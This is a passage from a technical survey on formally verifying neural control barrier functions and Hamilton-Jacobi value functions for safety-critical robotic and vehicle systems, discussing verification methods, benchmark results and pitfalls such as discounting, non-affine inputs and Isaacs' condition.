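The discount makes the iteration converge but overstates safety. With a discount factor of 0.9, if g is 1 now and the next state has value −0.1, the undiscounted value is −0.1, while the discounted one is 0.1 − 0.09 = 0.01. Even a perfectly trained network could therefore label some unsafe states as safe.

The proof consists of two implications:

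- Constraint satisfaction: if W(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0.
- Forward invariance: if W(x) ≥ 0, then W(f(x, π(x))) ≥ 0.

Here a state with g = 0 still counts as safe. The implications guarantee that the set is safe under π, but they do not bound how far W is from the true value. Yang and colleagues chose the implications because a neural network almost never satisfies the equation exactly.

Standard tools check whether the output of one network stays within a given set, but each implication involves two functions. Yang and colleagues therefore join the functions into one network with two outputs. The first output is y1 = W(x). The second is y2 = W(f(x, π(x))) for forward invariance and y2 = g(x) for constraint satisfaction. A counterexample is an input whose outputs satisfy two linear inequalities, y1 ≥ 0 and y2 < 0.

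The mixed-integer program then searches for an x in a box that puts the output in this quadrant. The program encodes each ReLU unit with the four inequalities and the binary variable described earlier. Yang and colleagues compute the bounds on each unit's input with CROWN, a method that propagates linear bounds through the layers. A unit whose input always has the same sign needs no binary variable. Their value and dynamics networks each have two layers of 32 units. The invariance program contains the value network twice and the dynamics network once, so it needs at most 192 binary variables, plus a few for clipping the policy.

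Like g and f, the policy π must be piecewise linear. Eight of the nine tasks use a linear policy clipped at the control limits, which is piecewise linear. Where the dynamics or the constraint are nonlinear, Yang and colleagues fit ReLU networks to them and prove the property for the fitted networks, so even a circular obstacle is approximated. They leave exact nonlinear verification to future work. The program could also include a bounded disturbance d as another unknown if f were piecewise linear in x and d together.

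The program has to use the non-strict inequality y2 ≤ 0 in place of y2 < 0, which can cause false counterexamples but not false proofs. A false counterexample can occur whenever y2 = 0, for example when a state well inside the set moves exactly onto its boundary. Yang and colleagues say incorrectly that it happens only when both outputs are 0.

**Training.** After pre-training, the method alternates between a gradient-based search for counterexamples and the exact program, and retrains the network on whatever they find. Yang and colleagues add three techniques:

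- A penalty during pre-training encourages nearby states to activate the same ReLU units, which leaves fewer linear pieces to check. For the unicycle task, it cut the final proof from 2,598 seconds to 11.6. Without it, three tasks exceeded the two-hour limit.
- The counterexample search turns to follow the boundary of the set when it gets close. Ordinary gradient steps stall there, because W at the current state and W at the next state increase in almost the same direction.
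- A regularisation term raises W at safe states from which the policy enters the set in one step. Without it, the certified set for the robot arm shrank to nothing.

The method produced a verified network for each of the nine tasks in Cersyve-9, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues built. In the table, the share certified is the fraction of the policy's safe states that W also labels as safe. Training time excludes pre-training.

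| Task | State variables | Dynamics | Share certified | Training (s) | Final proof (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | Linear | 94% | 28.5 | 0.5 |
| Pendulum | 2 | Nonlinear | 96% | 31.4 | 3.9 |
| Unicycle | 3 | Nonlinear | 91% | 175.0 | 11.6 |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Linear | 75% | 184.7 | 1.4 |
| Quadrotor | 4 | Nonlinear | 91% | 55.3 | 2.9 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Nonlinear | 40% | 83.3 | 171.5 |
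| Point mass | 4 | Nonlinear | 59% | 321.7 | 48.2 |
| Robot dog | 5 | Nonlinear | 87% | 333.7 | 311.9 |
| Robot arm | 6 | Linear | 40% | 853.8 | 5.5 |

The final proof was faster for the six-variable robot arm than for the four-variable cart-pole because the arm's dynamics are linear and need no network. The hard part for the arm was training, which called the verifier 15 times.

These shares are relative to the policy. Yang and colleagues count a state as safe if the policy keeps the system within the constraint for 100 steps from that state, so a better controller might keep many more states safe. The 94% for the double integrator doesn't account for those additional states.

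### Searching for regions instead of points

The exact program has to find, one at a time, the counterexamples that a gradient search misses. Clement and colleagues replace the gradient search with one that covers the whole state space. They label random states according to whether they violate either implication and train an ensemble of randomised decision trees on the labels. The trees divide the space into boxes, and the method keeps those that the ensemble classifies as violating. With high confidence, these boxes cover a chosen fraction of the violating volume. The method samples states from the boxes, discards any that satisfy both implications, and retrains on the rest. Once it finds no new counterexamples, it calls the same mixed-integer program as before, so an error in the boxes cannot cause a false proof.

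The figures below are averages over three random initialisations per method. In each cell, the first figure is for the gradient search and the second is for the region search.

| Task | Share certified | Calls to the exact program | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 96.9%, 97.4% | 1.0, 1.0 | 219, 108 |
| Unicycle | 94.3%, 94.6% | 1.3, 1.0 | 5,793, 1,287 |
| Cart-pole | 45.9%, 45.0% | 4.7, 2.0 | 8,326, 1,970 |
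| Robot arm | 49.0%, 69.9% | 9.0, 7.0 | 7,955, 1,732 |
| RoboRacer (a small racing car) | None, 61.6% | None, 6.3 | Over 9,000, 1,729 |

The certified set grew clearly for the robot arm and the racing car. For the pendulum and unicycle, its size changed by less than a percentage point, and for the cart-pole it shrank slightly. Clement and colleagues attribute the decrease to the curved boundary of the cart-pole's violating region, which axis-aligned boxes fit poorly. The robot arm's final proof took longer, 69.5 seconds instead of 47, possibly because the certified set is larger.

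The time savings depend on the baseline. Clement and colleagues tuned both methods for set size and few calls to the exact program, not for total time. Their gradient search took 7,955 seconds on the robot arm, but Yang and colleagues reported about 860 seconds for training and the final proof with their own settings and hardware. Better evidence comes from an experiment that replaced the boxes with uniform random sampling and changed nothing else. On the pendulum, uniform sampling needed 1,934 iterations and the boxes needed 1,563. On the robot arm, uniform sampling had not produced a verified network after 5,000 iterations, while the boxes produced one after about 2,100.

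The certificate also serves as a filter at run time. The filter takes a proposed action from any controller, computes the next state, and accepts the action if W is nonnegative there. Otherwise it applies the fixed policy, for which the invariance proof holds. By induction, a system that starts inside the set stays inside forever. The system can therefore use other controls that keep it in the set, even though the proof fixes the policy.

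The guarantee requires the learned model of the system to be exact on the certified set, but a margin can relax this requirement. If the predicted next state is wrong by at most ε, and W changes by at most L per unit of distance, it is enough to prove that W is at least L·ε at the predicted state. Clement and colleagues mention this margin but do not use it.

The verified model of the racing car is linear and assumes a free corridor of constant width. In simulations with a steering delay of 0.11 seconds and randomly placed obstacles, the usual controller crashed in all five runs, the fixed policy alone in four, and the filtered controller in none. However, the filtered car also braked whenever its predicted state fell outside the certified set. The verified model includes no braking, so these results support the whole system more than the certificate.

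### Keeping a choice among several controls

The earlier query for a finite list of N controls, with a separate disturbance d_n for each control u_n, also works in discrete time. The solver now searches for a state with W(x) ≥ 0 at which W(f(x, u_n, d_n)) < 0 for every n. The list can be a grid of values from an interval, which is sound because every grid value is a permitted control. For V = 0.25 − |x|, adding u = 0 to the two corners is enough. The list can also contain policies, such as one for passing an obstacle on the left and one for passing it on the right.

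The query grows with N because each control needs its own copy of the dynamics and value networks. With Yang and colleagues' network sizes, nine controls could require 64 + 9 · 128 = 1,216 binary variables.

*Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) covers systems controlled by choosing among finitely many modes. The candidate function is the largest of k linear functions, and the algorithm uses a tree to search for their coefficients. Each node holds linear constraints on the coefficients. The algorithm picks a candidate from a node, checks it, and refines the tree if the check fails.

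Defining the value function on sets of states also removes the choice of control. Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu (2026), in *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains*, let F(X) be all states that any permitted control can reach in one step from the set X. The value of X is then the smallest cost in X plus the value of F(X), with no minimum over u. The network's input must be a finite description of a set. The paper uses this value function to find the states from which a controller can reach a target and stay there. Its systems have no disturbance, and in a game F(X) would mix the two players' choices.

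### One-step barrier conditions

The barrier form also has a discrete-time version. For some γ between 0 and 1, every state with W(x) ≥ 0 must have a control u such that, for all d,

W(f(x, u, d)) ≥ (1 − γ)·W(x).

With γ = 1 the condition is plain invariance, and smaller values limit how fast W can fall. In continuous time γ can be any positive number, but in discrete time a value above 1 would allow W to become negative in a single step.

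Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, verify this condition without a policy. They note that it is generally not affine in u. Their disturbance w is added to the next state and has length at most w_max. If L is a Lipschitz constant for W, then w can lower W by at most L·w_max. They therefore require

W(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·W(x) + L·w_max,

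which contains no disturbance. (They allow a more general function in place of γ·W.)

The algorithm divides the states into boxes. At the centre of each box, it finds the best control by global optimisation over all of U, including its interior. If this control fails and the centre lies in the set, the centre is a counterexample. Otherwise, the algorithm tries to prove that the same control works throughout the box, and splits the box if it cannot. It also checks the value of L on each box.

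For example, in the earlier one-dimensional system, W = 0.0625 − x² marks the same interval as 0.25 − |x| but is smooth, as the algorithm requires. Let γ = 1 and w_max = 0.1. On the interval, L = 0.5, so W must be at least 0.05 at the next state before the disturbance acts. One box with u = 0 fails near its ends. With two boxes, each using the control that moves its centre to the origin, the next state can be up to 0.125 from the origin, where W is 0.047, so this also fails. With four boxes, the distance is at most 0.0625, W is at least 0.058, and the proof succeeds.

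Two boxes would have been enough without the Lipschitz margin, since 0.125 plus a disturbance of 0.1 is still below 0.25. The method never certifies an invalid function, but it can reject a valid one, either because of this margin or because it reaches its smallest box size and reports the centre as a possible counterexample.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, return to a fixed control law but train it together with W. They certify the result from samples, so no solver has to encode the dynamics. Suppose the law satisfies W(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·W + δ at every sample. To prove the weaker condition with some γ' > γ everywhere, each state must lie within a distance ε of a sample, where

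ε = (δ + (γ' − γ)·c) / (L·(L_f + 1 − γ')).

Here L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics under the control law, and c is the lowest value of W in the layer of the set that the samples cover. Deeper layers have a larger c and allow wider spacing between samples.

They tested this on a system with two state variables and no disturbance, using a network with two layers of 10 tanh units. With γ = 0.2 and γ' = 0.4, the permitted distance rises from about 0.003 near the boundary to about 0.06 where W is close to its maximum of 1. Dividing the set into 32 layers reduced the number of samples from 2.8 million to 274,000, and the check took 15 seconds. 112,000 samples were enough with γ' = 0.8. The number of samples still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

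In this experiment, Mulagaleti and Del Prete estimate L_f from the largest ratio of output change to input change among random pairs of states. This gives a lower bound on L_f, but the formula needs an upper bound, so the certificate isn't a proof. If the true constant is larger than the estimate, the samples are too far apart to rule out a violation between them.

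## Systems where checking extreme inputs fails

A convex function attains its maximum over a convex set at an extreme point, and a concave function attains its minimum at one. When the two players' inputs enter the rate p · f linearly and separately, the rate is affine in them, and therefore both convex and concave, so both players have optimal inputs at extreme points. Checking only extreme inputs can fail when the inputs multiply each other, when one control has to satisfy several conditions at once, or when an input appears inside a nonlinear function.

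### Inputs that multiply each other

The smallest example is x' = u · d, with both inputs in [−1, 1]. Let x ≤ 0 be unsafe and take the candidate W = x, so p = 1. For any control u, the worst disturbance is d = −sign(u), which makes W change at the rate −|u|. The best control is u = 0, which keeps x still, so the true max-min is 0 and W is valid. At the corners u = 1 and u = −1 the rate is −1, so a query that tries only these two controls rejects every state.

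For each fixed d, the rate is a straight line in u. The disturbance is chosen after the control, so the controller maximizes the smaller of u and −u. A minimum of linear functions is concave, so its maximum can lie between the extreme inputs. When u and d enter separately, the lines for different values of d are parallel, so their minimum is also a line and its maximum is at an extreme input.

Not every product causes trouble. Suppose the strength of the cart's brakes is uncertain by 30%, so that x2' = (1 + 0.3d)u. The two lines are 1.3·p2·u and 0.7·p2·u. They rise in the same direction, so full braking remains the best choice. In general, with one control and one disturbance, the rate is

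r + a·u + b·d + c·u·d,

and the lines for d = 1 and d = −1 have slopes a + c and a − c. A corner is optimal whenever |a| ≥ |c|. Otherwise the best control may be u = −b/c, where the lines cross and the disturbance has no effect.

For such systems, the query can be written without the best control. The rate is affine in each input when the other is fixed, so Isaacs' condition holds if U and D are convex. The disturbance can then be chosen first, and the solver searches for one x and one d at which the rate is negative at every corner of U. For W = x this requires d < 0 and −d < 0, which is impossible, so the solver certifies W.

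In this query d must range over its whole interval. For example, in the system x' = u · d − 0.1, setting d = 0 makes the control useless, so x falls at 0.1 per second under best play and W = x is invalid. Because u = d gives a rate of 0.9 at both d = 1 and d = −1, a query that checks only those values misses the counterexample and wrongly certifies W = x.

### One control for several conditions

A car approaches an obstacle with a truck close behind. One certificate requires u ≥ 0.9 so that the car stops in time, and another requires u ≤ 0.3 so that the truck does not hit the car. Each requirement can be met alone, but no u meets both. The product x' = u · d causes the same kind of problem, because a single u has to satisfy one linear inequality for d = 1 and another for d = −1.

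Write the conditions as r_j + a_j · u ≥ 0 for j = 1 to N, where r_j and a_j depend on the state. Choose weights λ_j ≥ 0 that add up to 1 and average the conditions:

Σ λ_j r_j + (Σ λ_j a_j) · u.

If some choice of weights makes the weighted average of the condition values negative for every u in U, then at least one condition fails at each u, so no control satisfies them all. For the car, equal weights give (u − 0.9)/2 + (0.3 − u)/2 = −0.3 for every u.

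The converse holds if U is closed, bounded and convex. The smallest of N numbers equals their smallest weighted average, so the best margin the controller can secure is the max over u of the min over λ of the expression above. This expression is affine in u and linear in λ, so the minimax theorem allows the two to change places. If no control works, the best margin is negative, and some λ must then make the average negative for every u. "No u works" is therefore equivalent to

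there is a λ ≥ 0 with Σ λ_j = 1 and Σ λ_j r_j + h_U(Σ λ_j a_j) < 0,

where h_U is the support function of U. This is a version of Farkas' lemma, a classical result on linear inequalities. The control has disappeared, and the solver can search for x and λ together as ordinary unknowns.

For x' = u · d and W = x, the weighted average of the rates at the corners of D is (λ1 − λ2)u. Its maximum over u is |λ1 − λ2|, which is never negative, so there is no counterexample. This average is also the rate at d = λ1 − λ2. Weights on the corners of D therefore correspond to an interior disturbance, and the query with one shared d is a shorter form of the Farkas query, with k unknowns for k disturbances instead of 2^k weights.

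A solver can return a false proof if its range for the multipliers is too small. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states the lemma for a system Λu ≤ ξ, which has a solution exactly when no z ≥ 0 satisfies Λᵀz = 0 and ξ · z = −1. If the truck required u ≤ 0.899 instead of u ≤ 0.3, the two conditions would be 0.001 apart and the multipliers in z would have to be 1,000. A solver limited to multipliers between 0 and 100 would find no such z and falsely conclude that the system has a solution. Scaling the multipliers to add up to 1 avoids this problem because each one then lies between 0 and 1. *Computing Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (2025) and *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* (2025) both normalise the multipliers and require strict inequalities before calling an SMT solver.

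These two works combine safety with stability. A control Lyapunov function measures, in some sense, the distance from a goal, and the controller must keep it decreasing. The decrease condition may require a robot to drive forward while the barrier condition requires it to stop, so the solver has to prove that at every state some control satisfies both. *Formal Verification of Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions for Safe Stabilization with Bounded Controls* also covers controls with bounded length, ‖u‖ ≤ B, by adding a multiplier for the bound. For conditions Au < b, the lemma amounts to λ · b + B‖Aᵀλ‖ > 0 for all weights λ, where B‖·‖ is the support function of the ball.

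*Verification and Forward Invariance of Control Barrier Functions for Differential-Algebraic Systems* (2026) applies the lemma to systems whose state must always satisfy additional equations besides the equations of motion, such as a robot hand that has to stay on a rail. These constraints also restrict the control, so the control has to satisfy them and the barrier condition together.

For ReLU networks, the exact verifier of Zhang and colleagues already contains such multipliers, one for the barrier condition and one for each control limit. Each additional certificate or corner of the disturbance set adds one row to the system and one multiplier to the query. Because the new multipliers are multiplied by quantities that depend on x, the query stays nonlinear even in regions where the network's gradient is constant.

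*Compatibility checking of multiple control barrier functions for input constrained systems* (Tan and Dimarogonas, 2022) avoids multipliers by solving for the control at one state at a time. When the set of controls is a polytope, a linear program at the centre of each cube of states finds the control that maximizes t, the smallest margin over all the conditions. For the car, it returns u = 0.6 with t = −0.3, the same value that the weights gave. The paper's formula defining compatibility puts "for every i" before "there is a u", which would allow a different control for each certificate, so the car would pass. The algorithm uses the intended order, which requires one control for all certificates.

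A negative t proves that the certificates conflict. A positive t proves that the same control works throughout a cube of side

2t / (L_A·‖u‖ + L_b),

where L_A and L_b bound how fast the coefficients a_j and r_j change with the state, and ‖u‖ is the largest component of u. The algorithm then divides whatever remains into smaller cubes. If it stops, its answer is exact, and it always stops if the certificates are compatible with some margin to spare. Requiring a margin of η also covers any disturbance that changes each rate by at most η. This is cruder than keeping the corners of D, because one disturbance may not be able to hurt every condition at once. For a neural certificate, L_A and L_b depend on how fast the network's gradient changes, and the number of cubes grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

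### Sums of squares and multilevel optimisation

When the dynamics and certificates are polynomials, algebra can show that the Farkas query has no solution. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is never negative, and convex optimisation can search for such a representation. To prove that φ1(x) ≥ 0 and φ2(x) ≥ 0 never hold together, one looks for sums of squares σ0, σ1 and σ2 with

σ0 + σ1·φ1 + σ2·φ2 = −1.

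The identity (x − 1) + (−x) = −1 proves that the conditions x − 1 ≥ 0 and −x ≥ 0 have no common solution, because the left side would be nonnegative at any such solution.

*Verification and Synthesis of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combines the sum-of-squares method with Farkas' lemma. *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* does the same and writes each multiplier as a square to make it nonnegative. Failing to find sums of squares of a given degree doesn't show that the condition is false. The method can treat a ReLU network one linear piece at a time, but it doesn't apply directly to networks with sine or tanh units.

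Kang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Verification and Synthesis of Robust Control Barrier Functions*, treat the whole condition as an optimisation problem with three levels. It minimises over states on the boundary of the set, maximises over controls and minimises over the uncertainty, which enters as J(x)ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ M. Both inner levels can be removed:

- The uncertainty contributes −M‖Jᵀp‖, where p is the gradient of the certificate. A new unknown z with z² = ‖Jᵀp‖² replaces the norm. The outer minimisation pushes z to the positive root.
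- For a convex control set, a control is optimal exactly when it satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, a list of polynomial equations and inequalities in u and one multiplier per control limit. The query includes u and the multipliers as unknowns.

The result is an ordinary minimisation over x, z, u and the multipliers. The step for the control requires the uncertainty to be additive. If ε multiplied u, the term −M‖Jᵀp‖ would also depend on u, and the controller would have to account for it. The query with one shared disturbance would still work, because a ball is convex.

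Kang and colleagues solve the minimisation with a sequence of semidefinite programs, which are convex problems over matrices. Each program gives a lower bound on the true minimum, so a bound of at least 0 certifies the barrier function. They tested the method on a Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, with the term x1·u in the second equation and |u| ≤ 5. The candidate sets were discs with squared radius θ. The method found the discs valid for θ = 0 and θ ≥ 1. For θ = 0.1 it returned the counterexamples x1 = 0, x2 = ±0.316, where the control has no effect and the rate is −0.09. An earlier sum-of-squares test also fails on this disc but gives no counterexample.

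With a disturbance of up to 0.1 in the second equation, their formula for the rate implies that a disc needs θ of at least about 1.18. No disc has a positive margin, because the rate is 0 wherever x2 = 0. For the best discs without a disturbance, the computed values lay within 10^-5 of 0 on either side, so whether a valid disc passes depends on numerical error. Ellipses can have a positive margin. With the disturbance, solving one relaxation gave an ellipse whose rate on the boundary is at least 0.24, and solving a tighter relaxation gave one with at least 1.06. Kang and colleagues say that the method handles only low-dimensional systems and cannot yet handle several barrier functions together.

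### Inputs inside nonlinear functions

Suppose a kite climbs at rate sin(2u) − 0.9, where u is its angle to the wind, between 0° and 90°. Let W = x, where x is the kite's height. The kite sinks at 0.9 at both ends of the range but climbs at 0.1 when u is 45°. W is therefore valid, but a query that checks only the two ends rejects it.

The solver can check a finite grid of angles and report a counterexample only if all of them fail at the same state. Steps of 30° are too coarse, because the best angles on that grid, 30° and 60°, give −0.034. Steps of 15° include 45° and pass. If the second derivative of the rate with respect to u is at most M in size, a grid with spacing s lowers the best rate by at most M·s²/8 when the maximum is in the interior. For the kite, M = 4 and steps of 30° give a bound of 0.137, close to the actual loss of 0.134. With m controls and n values for each, the grid has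 n^m entries, or 16,807 for five controls with seven values each.

Fixing a candidate control law u = π(x) avoids that growth, as in discrete time. The law can use the gradient of W, which the query already contains. For example, a boat with a restricted range of headings should steer along the horizontal part of the gradient when that heading is permitted, and otherwise take the closest permitted heading. This law gives the exact Hamiltonian, but the solver must be able to handle the trigonometry.

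If the control law is a large network, a verifier can bound the network's output instead of encoding the network. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) studies controllers that act on an estimate of the state, for example from a camera. For each state, the method computes a box that contains every output the controller could produce under the permitted estimation errors. It then lets the adversary choose u from that box, which gives a lower bound on the Hamiltonian.

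The proof becomes more conservative as the box grows. If the cart's controller produces something between 0.8 and 1, the proof has to assume 0.8, and the stopping distance from speed 1 rises from 1 to 1.67. Lin and colleagues suggest replacing the box with a shape that fits the outputs more closely, or using more computation to tighten the bounds on the network.

**A bound on the remainder.** The third substitute splits the dynamics into a part that is affine in u and a remainder, and treats the remainder as extra disturbance. Suppose the cart's brakes fade at full force, so that its acceleration is u − 0.2u² + d. The term −0.2u² lies between −0.2 and 0, so an extra disturbance with that range can replace it. When the cart is heading for the wall, the worst value of this disturbance is −0.2, which equals the true remainder at u = 1, so the replacement adds no conservatism.

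A straight line approximates the kite's sin(2u) term poorly over the full range of angles. The tangent at 45° is the constant 1, and the remainder falls as low as −1, which gives a worst rate of −0.9. If we restrict the angle to between 40° and 50°, the remainder's magnitude is at most 0.015 and the rate is at least 0.085. Vertovec and colleagues apply the same idea to the state, using a first-order Taylor expansion on each cell and bounds on the remainder.

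A nonlinear disturbance needs less work, because the solver already chooses d in the counterexample query. In the earlier example from Yaghoubi and colleagues, where the condition is quadratic in the disturbance w, the controller has to find the worst w at every state before it can choose u. Finding it requires solving a quadratic program, or a general nonlinear program for higher-order conditions. A proof can leave w as an unknown within its limits, as long as the solver supports the quadratic term.

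### What may shrink and what may grow

In a safety proof, all these substitutes may shrink the control set and enlarge the disturbance set, but never the reverse. Both changes lower the Hamiltonian, so a candidate that satisfies ∂W/∂τ ≤ H with the lowered Hamiltonian also satisfies it with the true one.

| Change | Effect on H | Proof that safe labels are right | Two-sided bound on the residual |
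|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer controls: corners, a grid, a fixed law | Lower or equal | Sound | Unsound |
| More disturbances: a remainder, a box around a controller's output | Lower or equal | Sound | Unsound |
| More controls: a polygon around a disc | Higher or equal | Unsound | Unsound |
| Fewer disturbances: only the corners of D when the worst d is inside | Higher or equal | Unsound | Unsound |

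A two-sided bound requires W to be close to V, so an error in either direction can invalidate it. For x' = u · d, the true value with any time remaining is V = x. If the Hamiltonian uses only the control's corners, it becomes H = −|p|. The candidate W = x − τ has a residual of exactly 0, and the solver certifies it as the exact value function. W is below V, so its safe labels are right, but it marks x = 0.5 as lost when one second remains, although the controller can hold the state there forever. The same query rejects the correct function W = x with a residual of 1.

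Solanki and colleagues describe CARe as applicable to arbitrary continuous-time reachability problems, but its two-sided query needs either the exact Hamiltonian H or a lower bound H_low and an upper bound H_high. With the bounds, the solver can check ∂W/∂τ ≤ min{0, H_low} + ε and ∂W/∂τ ≥ min{0, H_high} − ε. A grid of controls provides both bounds, since H lies between its value on the grid and that value plus M·s²/8.

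### Requiring a small residual for every control

When no formula gives the best control, Solanki and colleagues instead require a small residual for every permitted control. This would limit |p2| in their double integrator, and the limit has a general form.

With a single control in [−1, 1] that enters linearly, the residual at a state is a + b·u, where b is, up to its sign, the derivative of W in the direction in which the control pushes. The largest value of |a + b·u| is |a| + |b|, which u = 1 or u = −1 attains. The requirement is therefore

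|a| + |b| ≤ ε,

so W has to be nearly flat in the controlled direction. A useful value function is steep there wherever the control matters. The exact V of the cart at speed 1 towards the wall has the rate −1 + 2(u + d), which goes down to −4 when both inputs push towards the wall. The true value function passes this test only if ε is at least 4.

More training cannot fix this. Suppose the residual is at most ε in size for every control. Integrating it along any trajectory that stays in the checked region shows that W at the start differs from the trajectory's discounted cost by at most ε/λ, where λ is the discount rate. This holds for every control signal that keeps the trajectory in the region, so any two such signals from the same state have costs within 2ε/λ of each other. The test can therefore succeed only where the choice of control has little effect on the cost.

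The paper's own example fails this requirement. A vehicle that rests at the origin, in the middle of the target, has a cost of −0.5. If it accelerates for one second, brakes for one second and then stays at position 1, it leaves the target after the first second and its cost is −0.236. Both trajectories stay in the box that the solver checked. With λ = 1, the difference of 0.264 means that ε must be at least 0.132, so no differentiable function could have met the tolerance of 0.1 that the paper certified with the endpoint formula.

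When the control enters nonlinearly, the pair of bounds from a grid is a better fallback. It adds an error of M·s²/8, which a finer grid reduces, and it does not force W to be flat. But it requires a proven bound M on the second derivative of p · f in u throughout the region.

### When the order of moves changes the answer

Farkas multipliers and the query with one shared disturbance both rely on the minimax theorem, so they are unsafe to use on games that violate Isaacs' condition. In the earlier system x' = (u − d)² − 0.5, with both inputs in [−1, 1], the value is x − 0.5τ if the disturbance sees the control and x if the control sees the disturbance. At x = 0.3 with one second left, these values are −0.2 and 0.3.

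Anyone certifying such a system must specify whether the control or the disturbance moves first. A safe label proved against a disturbance that sees the control remains valid if the controller gets more information, because the controller can ignore it. The same does not hold for unsafe labels or two-sided bounds. CARe fixes the order with nonanticipative strategies, while Lin and colleagues define the general tube with anticipative ones. This choice does not affect their verification, because they fix the controller in advance and only minimisations remain.

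The solver can still handle a game of this kind with either a finite list of controls, each with its own copy of the disturbance d, or an exists-forall procedure, because both preserve the order of play.

Neural methods for difficult HJI equations do not yet fill this gap. Yang, Gim and Kim use "nonconvex" in their title to describe how the Hamiltonian depends on the gradient, and they assume payoffs that satisfy Isaacs' condition. Their policy iteration method fixes a feedback rule for each player, which removes the maximum and minimum and leaves a linear equation for the value. A network approximately solves that equation, the method updates both rules from the new gradient, and the cycle repeats.

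Yang, Gim and Kim prove that if each linear equation is solved exactly, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, up to an initial constant. Their proof requires a curved payoff, which a safety game lacks, and random noise that acts in every direction. The proven rate applies to the mean-square error over all states, so the error could still be large in a small region. In a two-dimensional path-planning game with a moving obstacle, the relative mean-square error was below 1%.

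The method's output is not a certificate either, because a fixed rule picks only one disturbance for each state. To prove anything about the learned function, the solver would have to consider every disturbance in D.
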